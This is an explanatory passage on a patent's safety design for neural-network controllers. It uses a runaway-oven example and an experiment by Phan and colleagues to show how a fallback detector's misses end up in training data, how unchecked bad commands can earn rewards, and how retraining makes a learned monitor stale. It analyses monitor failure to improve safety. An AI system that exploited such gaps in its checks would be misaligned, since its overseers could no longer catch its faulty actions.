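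This has a serious flaw, because an output that raised no alarm may still have been wrong. Suppose that in 20 out of 1,000 bakes, a dish rests against the probe, the network outputs 300 °C and the air passes 250 °C. The detector catches 15 of these breaches and misses 5. The filter discards the 15 and stores the 5 as good examples, along with the 980 normal bakes. The bad examples make up about 0.5% of the stored data, but they are the only ones with a dish against the probe, so every stored example of that situation trains the network to output 300 °C.

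Discarding the other 15 bakes doesn't teach the network what it should have done. For that, the network would need an example that pairs the same readings with a better command, such as 20 °C, which would switch the element off, and the filter doesn't create one.

Most of the stored data would also be of little use for training, because the stored answers are the network's own outputs. Training reduces the difference between the network's output and the stored answer. If the network output 260 °C for a loaf of bread, the stored answer is also 260 °C, so there is no difference to reduce. The data becomes more informative if a person reviews it. For a voice assistant, the patent suggests that users could say "good work" or "wrong result" to reward or penalise the network.

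An experiment by Phan and colleagues supports the use of penalties. They trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum and compared two ways of handling a command that the fallback might not be able to recover from. One replaced it with the fallback's command and trained the network only on the replacement. The other trained the network on its own bad command, with a large penalty. After a million training steps, they tested each network from 1,000 random starting positions. The networks trained on replacements produced unsafe commands in every run, and those trained with penalties produced none. The result was the same for two training algorithms.

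This is a simple simulated task, but it shows that good examples alone may not teach a network to avoid bad commands. The patent's filter provides even less information because it doesn't store a replacement command.

Phan and colleagues also use penalties to retrain a network while the machine is running. While the fallback controls the machine, the network continues to compute commands, which are tested only in simulation. The network receives a penalty for each command that would have triggered the fallback. This gives it training examples from the situations in which it failed. But the penalty depends on the same check that triggers the fallback, so a bad command that passes the check goes unpenalised and may earn a reward.

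The patent also suggests storing earlier versions of the network's weights, for example the last three, and restoring one after a triggering event. This can undo tampering or a bad round of retraining. Restoring old weights doesn't help if the fault was there from the start, as with the oven, whose original network also outputs 300 °C when the probe reads 215.

Retraining can also make a learned detector unreliable. For instance, VLA-FAIL's Mahalanobis score compares the network's internal values with those recorded after its original training. Retraining changes these values, so the detector needs new recordings and a new threshold. If nobody can modify the detector on the machine, as in some of the patent's designs, it would no longer match a network that keeps retraining there.
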